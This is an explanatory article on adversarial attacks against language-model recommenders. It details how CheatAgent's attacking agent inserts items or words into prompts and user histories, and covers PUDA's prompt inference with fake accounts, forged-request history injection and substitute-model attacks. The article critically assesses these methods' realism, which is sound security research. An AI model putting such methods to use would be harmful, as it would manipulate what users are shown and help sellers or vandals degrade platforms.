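# How language-model agents attack language-model recommenders by editing user histories and prompts

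## How a language model turns a user's history into recommendations

A recommender system predicts which film, product or song a person will want next, usually from a record of their past choices. Most conventional systems learn a list of numbers, called a vector, for every user and every item, and rank the items by how well their vectors match the user's. Scoring every candidate is slow when the catalogue is large, so platforms filter in stages and run their best models only on a short list, as Hua, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *How to Index Item IDs for Recommendation Foundation Models*. With a language model, the operator instead writes the user's past choices into a text prompt, asks what the user will want next, and takes the model's output as the recommendation.

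Text is easy to edit, which makes the recommender vulnerable to attack. Adding a few items to the list of past choices, or a few words to the question, can push the recommender towards a worse answer, and a second language model (the attacking agent) can search for the additions that do the most damage. *CheatAgent* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented attack of this kind and tests it on two victim recommenders, P5 and TALLRec.

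### One prompt, three parts

Here is a prompt for P5 from the CheatAgent paper, split into its parts. The right-hand column, read from top to bottom, is the whole prompt.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Template | What is the top recommended item for |
| User | User_637 |
| Template | who has interacted with |
| User history | item_1009, …, item_4045 |
| Template | ? |

The prompt template is the wording that stays the same for every user. The user history lists, in order, the items a person has clicked, bought, watched or played, and it changes with every new choice. The right answer here is item_1072, the item this user chose next.

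The template follows, nearly word for word, one in *OpenP5* (Xu, Hua and Zhang, 2023), an open-source platform for building recommenders of this type. Xu, Hua and Zhang wrote eleven versions of the next-item question, trained the model on ten and held this one back to test the model on unfamiliar wording. On MovieLens-1M, a standard set of film ratings, the top five recommendations included the right film for 19.2% of users with the new wording and 19.0% with a familiar one. So an innocent rephrasing of the question does little harm, and an attacker who wants to do damage through the template needs more than a paraphrase.

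### P5: items as numbers

In *Recommendation as Language Processing (RLP)*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2022) built P5 on T5, a language model from Google. T5's encoder converts the prompt into vectors, and its decoder then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. P5's two versions have 61 million and 223 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Geng and colleagues trained P5 on five kinds of task, including predicting star ratings and writing explanations, but only the next-item task matters here.

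Hua and colleagues give several reasons for identifying items by number instead of title. Titles are long, so the model has more chances to make a mistake and may write one that belongs to no real item. Unrelated items can also share words in their titles, as *The Lord of the Rings* and *The Lord of War* do. When the researchers made P5 use titles for Amazon's sports products, it scored zero on every measure.

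Numbers cause a milder version of the same problem, because the software that prepares text for the model splits them into pieces. For example, item_7391 becomes "item", an underscore, "73" and "91". P5 adds a marker to show that the four pieces form one name, but any other item whose number starts with 73 still shares a piece with this one, and the model may learn a relationship that does not exist. The way the operator assigns numbers therefore matters.

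Random numbering gives each item an arbitrary number. Items 4332 and 4389 then share the piece "43" by chance, and no amount of training data removes the overlap. Sequential numbering goes through users' histories one by one and gives each new item the next free number, starting at 1001; an item that already has a number keeps it. Two items that one person chose in a row may become 1001 and 1002, which split into "100" and "1", and "100" and "2". The shared piece is now rough evidence that the same people choose both items. It is rough because the last new item in one user's history and the first in the next user's also get neighbouring numbers, and a pair that ten people chose together gets numbers no closer than a pair that one person chose.

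If this scheme also numbered the items that researchers hide for testing, a hidden item would often get the number right after the user's last visible one, which would reveal the answer. Both Hua and colleagues and Xu and colleagues avoid this by numbering items from the training data only.

The numbering scheme has a large effect on accuracy. With the same unfamiliar wording on MovieLens-1M, Xu and colleagues' model put the right film in its top five for 19.2% of users under sequential numbering and 10.6% under random numbering. An item that an attacker adds to a history reaches P5 as a few digits. Those digits have different neighbours under each scheme, so an attack that works under one may not work under the other. Ning and colleagues tested both schemes.

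P5 uses beam search to produce a ranked list instead of a single answer. At each step the decoder keeps the 20 most probable partial answers, and it ends with 20 item names in order of probability. Hua and colleagues also set the probability of any item number that doesn't exist to zero.

### TALLRec: titles, and a yes or no

*TALLRec* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) starts from LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters, and identifies items in the prompt by title. In its sample prompt, the user liked *GodFather* and disliked *Star Wars*, and the model must answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the user will enjoy *Iron Man*. The correct answer is "No". The history consists of the ten films before the one being predicted, and a rating above 3 counts as a like.

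TALLRec never has to write a title, so it avoids the problem that made P5 fail with titles, but each run judges only one candidate. General knowledge about films can help an attacking agent somewhat when the prompt lists film titles, as TALLRec's does. It is hard to see how that knowledge would help against P5's prompts, which identify items by IDs such as item_1009.

Bao and colleagues froze LLaMA's original parameters and trained a small set of additional ones, which can be done on a single consumer graphics card. Training was necessary because the language models of the time were close to useless at this task without it. ChatGPT either refused to answer or always predicted that the user would like the item. The newer GPT-5 did not need this training. In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues gave it item descriptions and a user's past reviews, and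 it was competitive with a conventional recommender trained on around a million interactions.

Researchers still treat P5 and TALLRec as the reference cases, though both are old. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) name them as representative in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*. In *Retrieval-Augmented Purifier for Robust LLM-Empowered Recommendation*, Ning, Fan and Li (2025) sort language-model recommenders into those that use item numbers, those that use text, and hybrids. P5 and TALLRec cover two of these three families.

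Companies have since moved to larger systems. *PLUM* (2025) presents a language model that YouTube adapted to generate item identifiers, which is P5's basic idea. *RecoGEM* (Qiu, 2026) reports that another generative system has run for over nine months in applications with hundreds of millions of users. *Textual User Taste* (Damianou, 2026) reports that Spotify writes plain-language taste profiles for millions of listeners and uses them alongside the older vectors. *Explainable Recommendations at Scale* (Steele, 2026) explains that YouTube Music runs its language model offline because live use costs too much. Results on P5 and TALLRec apply to these systems only by analogy.

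### Measuring a good recommendation, and a spoiled one

To test a next-item recommender, researchers hide the last item in each user's history (the held-out item). They use the second-to-last item to choose settings during development and train the model on the rest. They then measure how high the model ranks the held-out item.

The most sensitive measure does not look at the list at all. Negative log-likelihood expresses how improbable the model finds the correct answer:

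loss = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the correct answer, and each p is the probability that the model assigns to that token, given the prompt and the correct tokens before it. Suppose the answer has two tokens, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2. The loss, with natural logarithms, is 1.15. If an added item in the history halves both probabilities, the loss rises to 1.84. An attacker wants to raise this loss, which training reduces. The loss responds to small changes that don't reorder the list, so an attacker can use it to see which edits are helping before any recommendation changes.

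Two standard scores rate the recommended list. The hit ratio, H@k, is the share of users whose held-out item appears anywhere in the top k recommendations. NDCG, written N@k, gives more credit the higher that item ranks. With a single held-out item per user, each user contributes 1/log₂(rank + 1) if the item is in the top k and zero otherwise, and N@k is the average over all users. An item in first place scores 1, second place 0.63, and third place 0.5.

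The scores tend to look low to a newcomer because the model has so many items to choose from. On Amazon's sports products, Geng and colleagues' larger model chose among 18,357 items and reached an H@5 of 0.0387, which means it succeeded for about 4% of users. The best conventional system they compared it with reached 0.0251, and five random picks would succeed about 0.03% of the time.

The damage from an attack is the relative drop in score, which is one minus the ratio of the score under attack to the clean score. For example, an attacker might tamper with the prompt and push one user's held-out item from second place to seventh.

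| Score | Clean (rank 2) | Under attack (rank 7) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| H@5 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| H@10 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| N@5 | 0.63 | 0 | 100% |
| N@10 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 47% |

The same drop in an item's rank can count as a total loss, a partial loss or no loss, depending on the metric. A reported relative drop therefore means little unless the reader knows which metric it refers to.

The CheatAgent paper calls relative drop "attack success rate", but it is not the share of attacks that succeed. If 1,000 users have a clean H@5 of 0.20, 200 of them have their held-out item in the top five. If an attack on all 1,000 cuts the score to 0.10, the relative drop is 50%, but the number of users with a hit has fallen by only 100, a tenth of those attacked. The other 800 had no hit to lose. The relative drop also offsets users who lose a hit with any users who gain one, so it is negative if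 the tampering improves the recommendations overall. When the clean score is very small, a few users can change the relative drop a lot.

TALLRec answers yes or no, so it needs a different score. Bao and colleagues used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen liked item above a randomly chosen disliked one. Perfect ordering gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. After training on 256 examples, TALLRec scored 0.72 on films, while the conventional systems scored at most 0.54 with the same data.

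Because random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, relative drops in AUC are hard to compare with drops in hit ratio. An attack that lowered TALLRec's AUC from 0.72 to 0.5 would make its answers useless, but the relative drop would be only 31%. The same damage to P5 would lower its hit ratio by close to 100%.

Security researchers divide attacks on recommenders by when the tampering takes effect. Evasion changes the input to a trained model so that the model gives a wrong output. Poisoning changes the data a model learns from so that the trained model behaves wrongly. A user history can serve as input today and as training data next month, so a single edit to it can be both evasion and poisoning.

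## What the attacker can change and what it can see

Papers on these attacks usually describe the attacker's access as "black-box", meaning that the attacker cannot look inside the model. In CheatAgent, which Ning and colleagues call black-box, the attacker cannot see the victim recommender's architecture, parameters or gradients (which show how a small change to the input would change the output), but can send inputs and read the output probabilities. Security researchers call this soft-label black-box access.

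The label leaves out most of what matters in practice. A shopper looking at a page of suggestions and an engineer rewriting the shop's prompts could both count as black-box attackers, as long as neither can see the model's parameters. It is more useful to ask about five separate powers:

1. Can the attacker edit the prompt template?
2. Can the attacker edit a real user's history?
3. Can the attacker send trial inputs, and how many?
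4. Does the attacker see probabilities, or only a ranked list?
5. Does the attacker know the held-out item?

CheatAgent uses all five.

### Why CheatAgent needs the right answer

The goal of the attack fits on one line:

choose δ to maximise L(X̂, Y), with at most Δ insertions

Here δ stands for the insertions, X̂ for the prompt that contains them, Y for the held-out item and L for the loss, the negative log-likelihood. The insertions can be words in the template or items in the history, so the attacker must be able to edit both. To compute L, the attacker must send X̂ to the recommender, get probabilities back and know which item is Y.

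CheatAgent computes this loss repeatedly to find the sensitive places in the prompt, choose a starting point for the attacking agent, grade the agent's proposals and pick the final insertion. Ning and colleagues count 490 queries for each input they attack.

CheatAgent needs the probability of an item that the attacker names, wherever that item ranks. Probabilities for the top few recommendations would not be enough. If a service listed only its ten best items with their probabilities, the attacker could track the held-out item only while it stayed among the ten, and it would drop off the list once the attack began to work.

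Ning and colleagues wrote two instructions for the attacking agent. In the one for template edits, they give the agent the original prompt and "the prediction", which comes from a slot named Target, and ask for a few letters or words that would change the prediction. Elsewhere they use "target" for the right answer, so the agent apparently sees the held-out item, though the word "prediction" leaves some doubt. The instruction for history edits has no such slot. The agent receives the user's history and has to name items the user would not be interested in. An outsider who had the history could use that instruction as it stands, but would have trouble scoring the agent's suggestions, because the loss is calculated against the held-out item.

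On a live service, the held-out item is a choice that the user has not made yet, so nobody knows it, including the people who run the service. CheatAgent in its published form can therefore run only on old data, where the next choice is already on record. (TALLRec is a milder case, because the attacker only has to know whether the answer is yes or no, which an outsider could guess.)

CheatAgent chooses its insertions using the held-out item, which is also the item used to measure the damage. An attacker who had to guess that item would probably do less damage by this measure, though how much less is unknown. The published results are best read as what an unusually well-informed attacker can do.

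An attacker that doesn't know which item the user will choose next can instead target the item the recommender currently ranks first. *Defending Substitution-Based Profile Pollution Attacks on Sequential Recommenders* (Yue, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) describes such an attack on conventional recommenders. The attack replaces a few items in a user's history, and its untargeted version pushes the model away from its top-ranked item. CheatAgent could do the same, but its goal would be different, because P5's top-ranked item is usually not the one the user goes on to choose.

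A targeted attack avoids the problem because an attacker who wants to promote a product knows which product it is and can measure progress by its rank. Promotion also seems the more likely motive. A seller gains from it, while it is harder to see who gains from making everybody's recommendations worse, apart from a rival platform or a vandal.

### The owner as the attacker

In an appendix, Ning and colleagues call their assumptions about access "slightly strong", because attackers do not always own the system and may be unable to change the prompt. They have in mind an attacker who does own it, such as a system manager or developer who tests the recommender before release. The owner can read histories and modify prompts, and has old logs that contain each user's next choice.

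The paper gives two examples of user slips that the owner might want to test for, to see whether they spoil the recommendations. A shopper who speaks little English might type a stray "a" into a request to a shopping assistant such as Amazon's Rufus. Another might click on a product with an enticing title and not like it, which leaves a misleading item in the history.

That is a sensible reason to run CheatAgent, but people make slips more or less at random, whereas CheatAgent searches for the insertions that do the most harm. Random insertions, which Ning and colleagues tested as a comparison, are a better model of a stray click. CheatAgent's worst-case results matter mainly if someone is deliberately attacking the recommender.

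If the attacker is the owner, the black-box restriction is also hard to explain. A company that runs its own copy of P5 or TALLRec can see the parameters and gradients, and could use them to search for harmful edits more directly, as the 2022 attack on conventional recommenders does. The restriction makes more sense for a company that rents its language model from a provider. That company still writes the template and stores the histories, so if the provider returns the probability of any answer the company names, the company has everything CheatAgent needs without access to the parameters or gradients.

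### Giving up the template

In April 2025, Ning and colleagues reused the attack to test RETURN, a defence that removes suspicious items from histories. They dropped the template edits, arguing that attackers and users usually have no access to the prompt in real applications, which makes attacks on it infeasible. They kept the history edits, with the same budget of three.

This attack is more realistic because the attacker no longer has to edit the template, but an outsider still could not run it without the recommender's probabilities and the true next item. The experiments use CheatAgent's original code to generate the insertions, and the paper's formula for the attack still measures damage against the true next item.

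Dropping the template also puts more weight on the claim that outsiders can edit histories. That claim has better support than one might expect.

### How outsiders reach a real user's history

Clickbait requires the least access. An attacker lists products with attractive pictures and titles on a shopping site, people click on them, and the site adds the clicks to their histories. In the RETURN paper's example, a tie appears in the history of someone who has looked at a skirt and heels, and the recommender can no longer infer whether this person wants men's or women's clothes. The attacker doesn't need access to anyone's account, but has little control over who clicks or when. Clickbait therefore can't choose insertions separately for each user, as CheatAgent does.

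Forged web requests give the attacker much more control. *Take This Personally* (Xing, Meng and colleagues, USENIX Security 2013) showed that such requests worked against YouTube, Google and Amazon. If a person who is logged in to YouTube visits a page the attacker controls, the page can make their browser send a request to YouTube in the background. YouTube treats the request as the person's own and adds a video they never watched to their history.

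The researchers tried to promote one moderately popular YouTube channel to 22 volunteers with long viewing histories. Each volunteer then watched three videos they chose themselves. For 14 of the 22, the suggestions beside each one included at least one video from the promoted channel. Long histories seemed to offer some protection, but there were exceptions. One account with almost 3,500 recorded views showed the promoted videos almost 80% of the time.

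The researchers used new accounts on Amazon, which at the time based these recommendations on a visitor's most recent browsing and searches. They tried to promote the 100 best-selling products in each of 32 categories and succeeded about 78% of the time on average. Obscure products were harder to promote, probably because few purchases linked them to other products.

Xing and colleagues needed no probabilities to attack YouTube or Amazon. To find out which videos to inject, they read a published description of YouTube's system, watched candidate videos from new accounts and noted what YouTube recommended next. For Amazon, they opened the pages of related products and checked what appeared on the home page.

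The study by Xing and colleagues establishes that strangers have altered the histories of real people on large commercial services, and that the recommendations changed as a result. But the study is old, and it does not show how a language model would respond to a false entry. Xing and colleagues also call the specific attacks fragile. A site can block forged requests by accepting only those that carry a token it has issued, though it can then no longer record what people do elsewhere on the web. The effect can also be brief. One type of attack on Google's search results wore off after ten minutes or four searches, whichever came first.

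An attacker can also edit a user's history through malware on the user's device. In *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction*, Yue, He and colleagues (2021) assume that the attacker has planted such malware, leave the details to security specialists, and study which items it should add.

An outsider who gets in by any of these routes can still do less than CheatAgent, because a false click is recorded when it is made and so goes at the end of the history. CheatAgent can insert an item between two older ones, and Ning and colleagues found that insertions between influential neighbours did more damage.

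Running trials is a bigger problem. Unless the service accepts made-up histories as input, every trial on a real account adds a real entry to its history. An attacker who ran 490 trials this way would fill the history with junk entries long before settling on three insertions, so the attacker needs to run the trials somewhere else.

### Practising on a copy

The usual solution is to build a substitute model that imitates the victim closely enough for attacks on it to also work on the victim. Yue, He and colleagues note that recommenders generally return rankings, not probabilities. They create a made-up history by giving the victim a random item, adding one of the 100 items it recommends, and repeating the process with the longer history. After generating 5,000 histories this way, they train the substitute to rank items in the same order as the victim did. Since the attacker owns the substitute,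 they can use its gradients to choose which items to add to a real history.

The paper limits the attacker to 5,000 queries and counts a whole history as one query. A made-up MovieLens history is 200 items long and each step returns a new list, so the attacker receives close to a million lists for that dataset. But the attacker makes these queries only once, whereas CheatAgent needs 490 new queries for every input.

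On average, the substitute's top ten shared only 57% of its items with the victim's, but the copies were still good enough to be useful. On Steam, a video game dataset, Yue and colleagues added two items to each history and raised the promoted item's N@10 from 0.070 to 0.381. The test was easy because they ranked each item against only 100 others instead of the full catalogue.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems*, also build a substitute from ranked lists. They then favour items that people often choose together with the promoted one, so that the false entries look more natural. The attacker therefore also needs records of what other people chose, which the term "black-box" does not imply.

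Both attacks targeted conventional recommenders. Language-model recommenders pose an extra difficulty because their answers also depend on a prompt that the attacker cannot see.

### Guessing the hidden prompt

*Privacy Risks of LLM-Empowered Recommender Systems* (2025) describes an attack that tries to reconstruct the victim's whole prompt, including the instructions and the user's history, from the raw scores behind its probabilities. A service that exposes these scores may let an attacker recover prompts as well as measure damage.

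Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot read or edit the system prompt and can send only a limited number of queries, which return recommendations without probabilities. They call earlier work that relies on direct access to the system prompt "fundamentally ill-posed", and name CheatAgent as an example. Their own attack, PUDA, promotes unpopular items.

The attacker has access and abilities that CheatAgent's attacker lacks. It gets a sample of real data, 20% of all interactions, on the grounds that some of this information is public, as Amazon reviews are. It can also create fake accounts and rewrite the promoted item's title, as a seller could.

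PUDA uses an evolutionary search to infer the prompt. In outline, it works like this:

1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reads examples of histories together with the item that each user chose next. It proposes several instructions that could have led a model from one to the other.
2. The attacker tries each instruction on a substitute model and scores it by the substitute's hit ratio.
3. GPT-4o combines the two best instructions into new ones and rewrites parts of other good ones. The best instruction so far always survives into the next round.
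4. When a round brings no improvement, the search stops. The best instruction then stands in for the hidden prompt.

The attacker uses this instruction to train the substitute on the real histories in the sample and on altered copies. To make the copies, the attacker swaps or deletes items, or cuts out a shorter stretch. The attacker then queries the victim once per copy for recommendations.

The attacker cannot see the hidden prompt, so it scores each guess by how well the wording helps a substitute model predict what people choose. The resulting prompt may therefore read nothing like the original. But rewording the question made little difference to P5, so the attacker may only need a prompt that has the same effect.

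Zhao and colleagues' search produced closer agreement between the trained substitute and the victim than two other methods of finding prompts, on all three datasets. Agreement was weakest for the top five items, which users are most likely to see. The substitute and the victim were both Llama models, with one and three billion parameters, and a real attacker could not count on having a substitute so similar to the victim.

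In PUDA, the attacker rewrites the promoted item's title in the style of titles the recommender favours, and gives fake accounts histories that mix the item with popular ones. The attacker does not change real users' histories. The fake histories take effect only when the operator retrains the recommender on them.

On Amazon's beauty products, the attack almost quadrupled the hit ratio for promoted items in the top ten (HR@10), but only from 0.0105% to 0.0405%. Across the dataset's 40,226 users, that would mean about sixteen people seeing a promoted item, up from about four. The fake accounts, at 2% of users, would number about 800. On Goodreads, a book dataset, HR@10 was zero before and after the attack. On Steam, it rose from zero to 0.0105%.

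PUDA's task was hard because Zhao and colleagues chose five of the least popular items in each dataset. Yue, He and colleagues found popular items much easier to promote, so an attacker with a better-known product might do better. Still, these numbers do not show that an outsider with realistic access can have much effect on a language-model recommender.

The table compares the attacks by the access each one uses. Only CheatAgent needs the user's next choice to decide what to insert. The attacks in which an outsider edits a real history all targeted conventional recommenders, which have no prompt template to edit.

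| Attack | Edits template? | Edits a real user's history? | Trial inputs | What the attacker sees | Needs the next item? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheatAgent, Ning and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | Yes, at any position | 490 per input | Probabilities | Yes |
| CheatAgent in the RETURN tests, Ning and colleagues, 2025 | No | Yes, at any position | Yes | Probabilities | Yes |
| PUDA, Zhao and colleagues, 2026 | No | No; uses fake accounts and a new title | Limited number | Recommendations only, plus 20% of interactions | No |
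| Forged requests, Xing and colleagues, 2013 | No template | Yes, adds new entries | From the attacker's own accounts | Recommendations on the page | No |
| Substitute model, Yue and colleagues, 2021 | No template | Yes, at the end | 5,000 made-up histories | Ranked list of 100 | No |
| Replaced items, Yue and colleagues, 2022 | No template | Yes, replaces old items | Unlimited, on the model itself | The whole model | No; can use the model's top choice |
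| Natural-looking additions, Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | No template | Yes, at the end | Limited number | Ranked list, plus records of items chosen together | No |

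## How the attacking agent finds a place and an insertion

MovieLens-1M contains about 3,000 films, so an attacker who wants to add three of them to a user's history has about 4.5 billion sets to choose from, before deciding where each film should go. CheatAgent makes the search manageable by first picking three places in the prompt and then looking for one insertion at each place. It uses a language model to generate candidates and the victim recommender's responses to identify which ones do damage.

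The aim is to raise the victim's loss L(X̂, Y) on the held-out item as far as the budget Δ allows. Ning and colleagues write the limit as

‖X̂ − X‖₀ ≤ Δ

where X is the original prompt and X̂ is the prompt after the insertions δ.

The double bars stand for Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. This is an odd measure for insertions because adding one item to a history shifts every later item by one, so nearly every position after it would count as different if the definition were applied literally. In the experiments, the limit is three inserted words or items. In their later paper on RETURN, Ning and colleagues limit the size of δ itself, which is clearer. An inserted item counts as one toward the limit, even though P5 processes its number as several tokens.

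### Choosing three places

CheatAgent hides one word or item of the prompt at a time behind a placeholder and queries the victim again. The importance of position i is the rise in loss:

Iᵢ = L(X with position i masked, Y) − L(X, Y)

In an invented example, a user has watched four films, and the victim gives a probability of 0.30 to the held-out film, which we can treat as a single token.

| Masked film | Probability of held-out film | Loss | Importance |
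|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 1.20 | – |
| A | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.12 | 2.12 | 0.92 |
| C | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.32 | 1.14 | −0.06 |

Masking film B cuts the probability from 0.30 to 0.12, which gives an importance of ln(0.30/0.12), or about 0.92. Only the ratio matters, so a fall from 0.030 to 0.012 would give the same importance. Film D has negative importance because the victim model predicts slightly better without it.

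CheatAgent keeps the Δ places with the highest scores. They can be in the template or in the history.

After some experimenting, Ning and colleagues changed the procedure for histories to mask two neighbouring items together and put the insertion between them, which did more damage than masking single items. Their explanation is that the recommender relies heavily on the order of a user's choices. If films B and C together are good evidence for the held-out film, an unrelated film between them breaks up the sequence.

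Masking in pairs has two side effects. If film B is very important, the pairs A–B and B–C will both score highly, and two of the three insertions may end up on either side of B. Masking a pair also removes more information from the prompt than masking a word, so places in the history have an advantage over places in the template if all are ranked together, as the published algorithm implies.

The importance score is only a proxy for the effect of an insertion, because it measures the harm from removing something, while the attacker adds something and leaves the original in place. An item can be essential to the prediction even if inserting something next to it has little effect. CheatAgent also does the masking only once, at the start, although the first insertion might change which of the other places matter. The placeholder is unusual in a prompt, particularly for TALLRec, because LLaMA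 was not trained on text with masked words. Some of the measured rise in loss may therefore come from the placeholder itself rather than the missing word.

### Ten random starts

The attacking agent is a T5 model, from the same family as the model inside P5. It receives a written instruction and generates candidate insertions. The instruction includes the position of the insertion when a word is added to the template, but not when an item is added to the user's history. The agent therefore has to choose an item the user would dislike without information about which two items it will go between.

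CheatAgent keeps the wording of the instruction and T5's parameters fixed and adjusts a prefix, a short run of vectors in front of the instruction. A language model first converts every token into a vector, so an attacker who runs the model can feed in vectors that correspond to no word.

*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) explains that a language model is much more likely to write "Obama" after the word "Barack". A prefix steers the model in the same way, but training can set its numbers to any values, including ones that no word has. Li and Liang left the language model unchanged and trained a prefix with only 0.1% as many parameters. This worked about as well as retraining the whole model for turning tables of data into sentences.

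Li and Liang's prefix supplies values at every layer of the model. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) uses a simpler version that trains vectors only at the input. CheatAgent is closer to this version because it joins its prefix to the instruction at the input.

A prefix needs starting values. Ning and colleagues worry that a poor start could leave the search stuck, so CheatAgent tries k random prefixes and gets n candidates from each:

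Bⱼ = A(Fⱼ ⊕ P), for j = 1 to k

A is the attacking agent, P is the instruction, Fⱼ is the j-th random prefix, ⊕ means joining the two, and Bⱼ is the resulting set of n candidates. The attack uses k = 10 and n = 10 against P5, and k = 6 and n = 12 against TALLRec.

The attacker inserts each candidate at the chosen place, one at a time, and records the victim's loss. The prefix that produced the most damaging candidate becomes the starting prefix, F₀. The attacker judges later candidates against L_max, the loss that this candidate caused.

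Choosing a prefix by its best candidate is noisy, because a prefix with nine harmless candidates and one that happens to do a lot of damage ranks above a prefix with ten fairly damaging ones. Ning and colleagues found that changing k made little difference, while a larger n did more damage and took longer. One likely reason is that the final insertion comes from a batch of n candidates, so a larger n makes the batch more likely to include a damaging one, whereas k affects only the start.

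T5's knowledge of films doesn't help with P5's numbered items. T5 also learned something about numbers from ordinary text, but Hua and colleagues found that this prior knowledge made P5's recommendations worse, so they gave the number tokens random vectors before training. Xu and colleagues, whose data preparation Ning and colleagues follow, did the same. The attacking T5 and the victim therefore share a vocabulary, but whatever T5 associates with "1009" is unrelated to the film with that number. T5's candidates are closer to guesses than to informed choices, and the attack relies on the victim's responses to sort them. Ning and colleagues don't describe any check that a proposed number belongs to a real item.

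### Adjusting the prefix

CheatAgent next tries to improve on F₀. The agent writes a batch of n candidates, the attacker tests each one on the victim, and each candidate gets a label:

label(δ) = +1 if L(X with δ inserted, Y) ≥ L_max, and −1 otherwise

The attacker then computes another loss, this time entirely within its own model:

L_F = label(δ₁) × L_A(δ₁) + … + label(δₙ) × L_A(δₙ)

L_A(δ) measures how improbable it is that the attacking agent would write candidate δ, given the current prefix and instruction. It is the same negative log-likelihood as before, averaged over the candidate's tokens, but it belongs to the attacking T5 and not to the victim. Reducing L_F makes the positive candidates more probable and the negative ones less probable. The update moves the prefix a small step in that direction:

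new F = old F − γ × ∇L_F

Here ∇L_F is the gradient of L_F with respect to the numbers in the prefix. The step size γ is 0.1, and CheatAgent repeats the cycle for up to five rounds.

CheatAgent can use gradients to attack a black-box victim because it computes them on T5. Computing a gradient requires full access to a model, which the attacker has for T5 but not for the victim. CheatAgent uses only the victim's loss for each candidate, which it reduces to plus or minus one.

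Apart from averaging over tokens, CheatAgent's update is the same as REINFORCE, a standard rule in reinforcement learning, with a reward of plus or minus one. Ning and colleagues present CheatAgent as an alternative to earlier attackers based on reinforcement learning, which they say handle text badly and start without general knowledge. Since CheatAgent also learns from the victim in a conventional way, its novelty is mostly in using a language model to write the candidates.

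### A threshold that almost nothing passes

With P5, L_max is the highest loss among 100 candidates, and a new candidate counts as positive only if its loss is at least that high. The invented example continues with four candidate insertions at one place. The loss without any insertion was 1.20.

| Candidate | Probability of held-out film | Loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.05 | 3.00 (the highest of the 100) | +1 |
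| Q | 0.06 | 2.81 | −1 |
| R | 0.25 | 1.39 | −1 |
| S | 0.33 | 1.11 | −1 |

Candidate Q is a very good insertion for the attacker because it cuts the probability of the held-out film to a fifth, while candidate S improves the recommendation. Both get the same label, and the update makes the agent less likely to write either.

Most candidates in the first round will be negative. If the agent repeats the ten candidates that F₀ produced in the initial search, the best candidate from that search ties with itself and counts as positive, and the other nine are negative unless one of them also ties. If the agent writes ten new candidates, none may be positive. Ten candidates drawn in the same way as the first hundred would include one that beats the best of that hundred only about one time in eleven. F₀ may be somewhat better than the average random prefix, which would improve those odds, but CheatAgent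 chose it because of one candidate.

A batch of nine or ten negative labels gives the agent very little guidance. The update lowers the probability of those candidates, but nothing directs the freed probability towards items that would do more damage. L_F also has no lower limit and keeps falling as the probability of the negative candidates approaches zero. Many such updates could ruin the agent's ability to write anything sensible, though five small steps probably can't do much harm. A gentler threshold, such as the median loss of the batch, would label about half the candidates positive and give Q and S opposite labels.

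The initial search sets the threshold, and the algorithm has no later step that raises it. If the threshold stays fixed, the labels become more informative once the agent starts to match the old record, but they no longer distinguish a candidate that equals the record from one that far exceeds it.

The prefix probably learns little in five rounds. Lester and colleagues trained theirs for 30,000 steps of 32 examples each, on tasks with known correct answers. CheatAgent takes at most five steps, each with ten candidates and a label that is nearly always the same. Random starting values also worked worst in Lester and colleagues' tests, except with their largest, 11-billion-parameter model.

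T5 is also an awkward choice for this method. It was trained to fill gaps in text, with special markers showing where the gaps were, and never on natural text without the markers. Lester and colleagues found that this made it difficult to steer with a prefix alone. On many tasks their medium-sized models never produced a valid answer, and the two most common failures were copying part of the input and writing nothing. More training on ordinary text helped, but Ning and colleagues do not mention doing this, or say which size of T5 they used.

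If the attacking T5 also tended to copy its input, it would often propose items already in the user's history. Those items would be poor answers to a question about what the user dislikes, though a repeated item in the wrong place might still disrupt the victim model's recommendations.

The updates added some damage in most of the tests where Ning and colleagues compared the attack with and without them. But trying a few more batches of candidates from a changing prefix might help even if the agent learned nothing about the victim. I expect the rounds work more as extra search than as training.

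### The final choice

After the last update the agent writes a final batch, and the attacker picks the candidate with the highest value of

L(X with δ inserted, Y) + λ × similarity(X with δ inserted, X), with λ = 0.01

A separate language model, bge-large-en, converts the original and altered prompts into vectors. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between these vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. This term is meant to favor insertions that preserve the prompt's meaning.

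The similarity term has a weight of 0.01, so it has almost no influence on which candidate wins. Suppose one candidate leaves the prompt with a similarity of 0.99 and another with 0.89, a large gap for such a small edit. That gap is worth only 0.001 in the formula. If the first candidate cuts the held-out film's probability to 0.05, the second wins by cutting it to 0.0499. The term can break a near-tie, but it does little to steer CheatAgent toward inconspicuous insertions.

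The formula also covers only the final batch. If the initial search found an insertion with a loss of 3.00 and the best candidate in the final batch has a loss of 2.80, the attacker gets the weaker 2.80 insertion. Keeping the best candidate from every round would avoid this without extra queries.

CheatAgent then repeats the whole procedure at the next place, with new random prefixes. Every formula compares a candidate with the original prompt X, so as written, each of the three insertions is the best one to make on its own. Together they may not be the best set, since two insertions can do much the same damage, and the second then adds little. However, Ning and colleagues say that the attacker inserts the chosen candidate into X, so their program may build up the insertions one after another. Testing all combinations would take too much computation, since 100 candidates at each of three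 places give a million combinations.

### Where the 490 queries go

Ning and colleagues do not break down their count of 490 queries per input. The following is a reconstruction from their settings for P5.

| Stage | Calculation | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Random starts | 3 places × 10 prefixes × 10 candidates | 300 |
| Updates and final choice | 3 places × 5 batches × 10 candidates | 150 |
| Clean prompt and masking | What remains | 40 |
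| Total | | 490 |

At each place, five updates and a final choice require only five new batches, because the first update can use F₀'s original candidates, whose losses the attacker already has.

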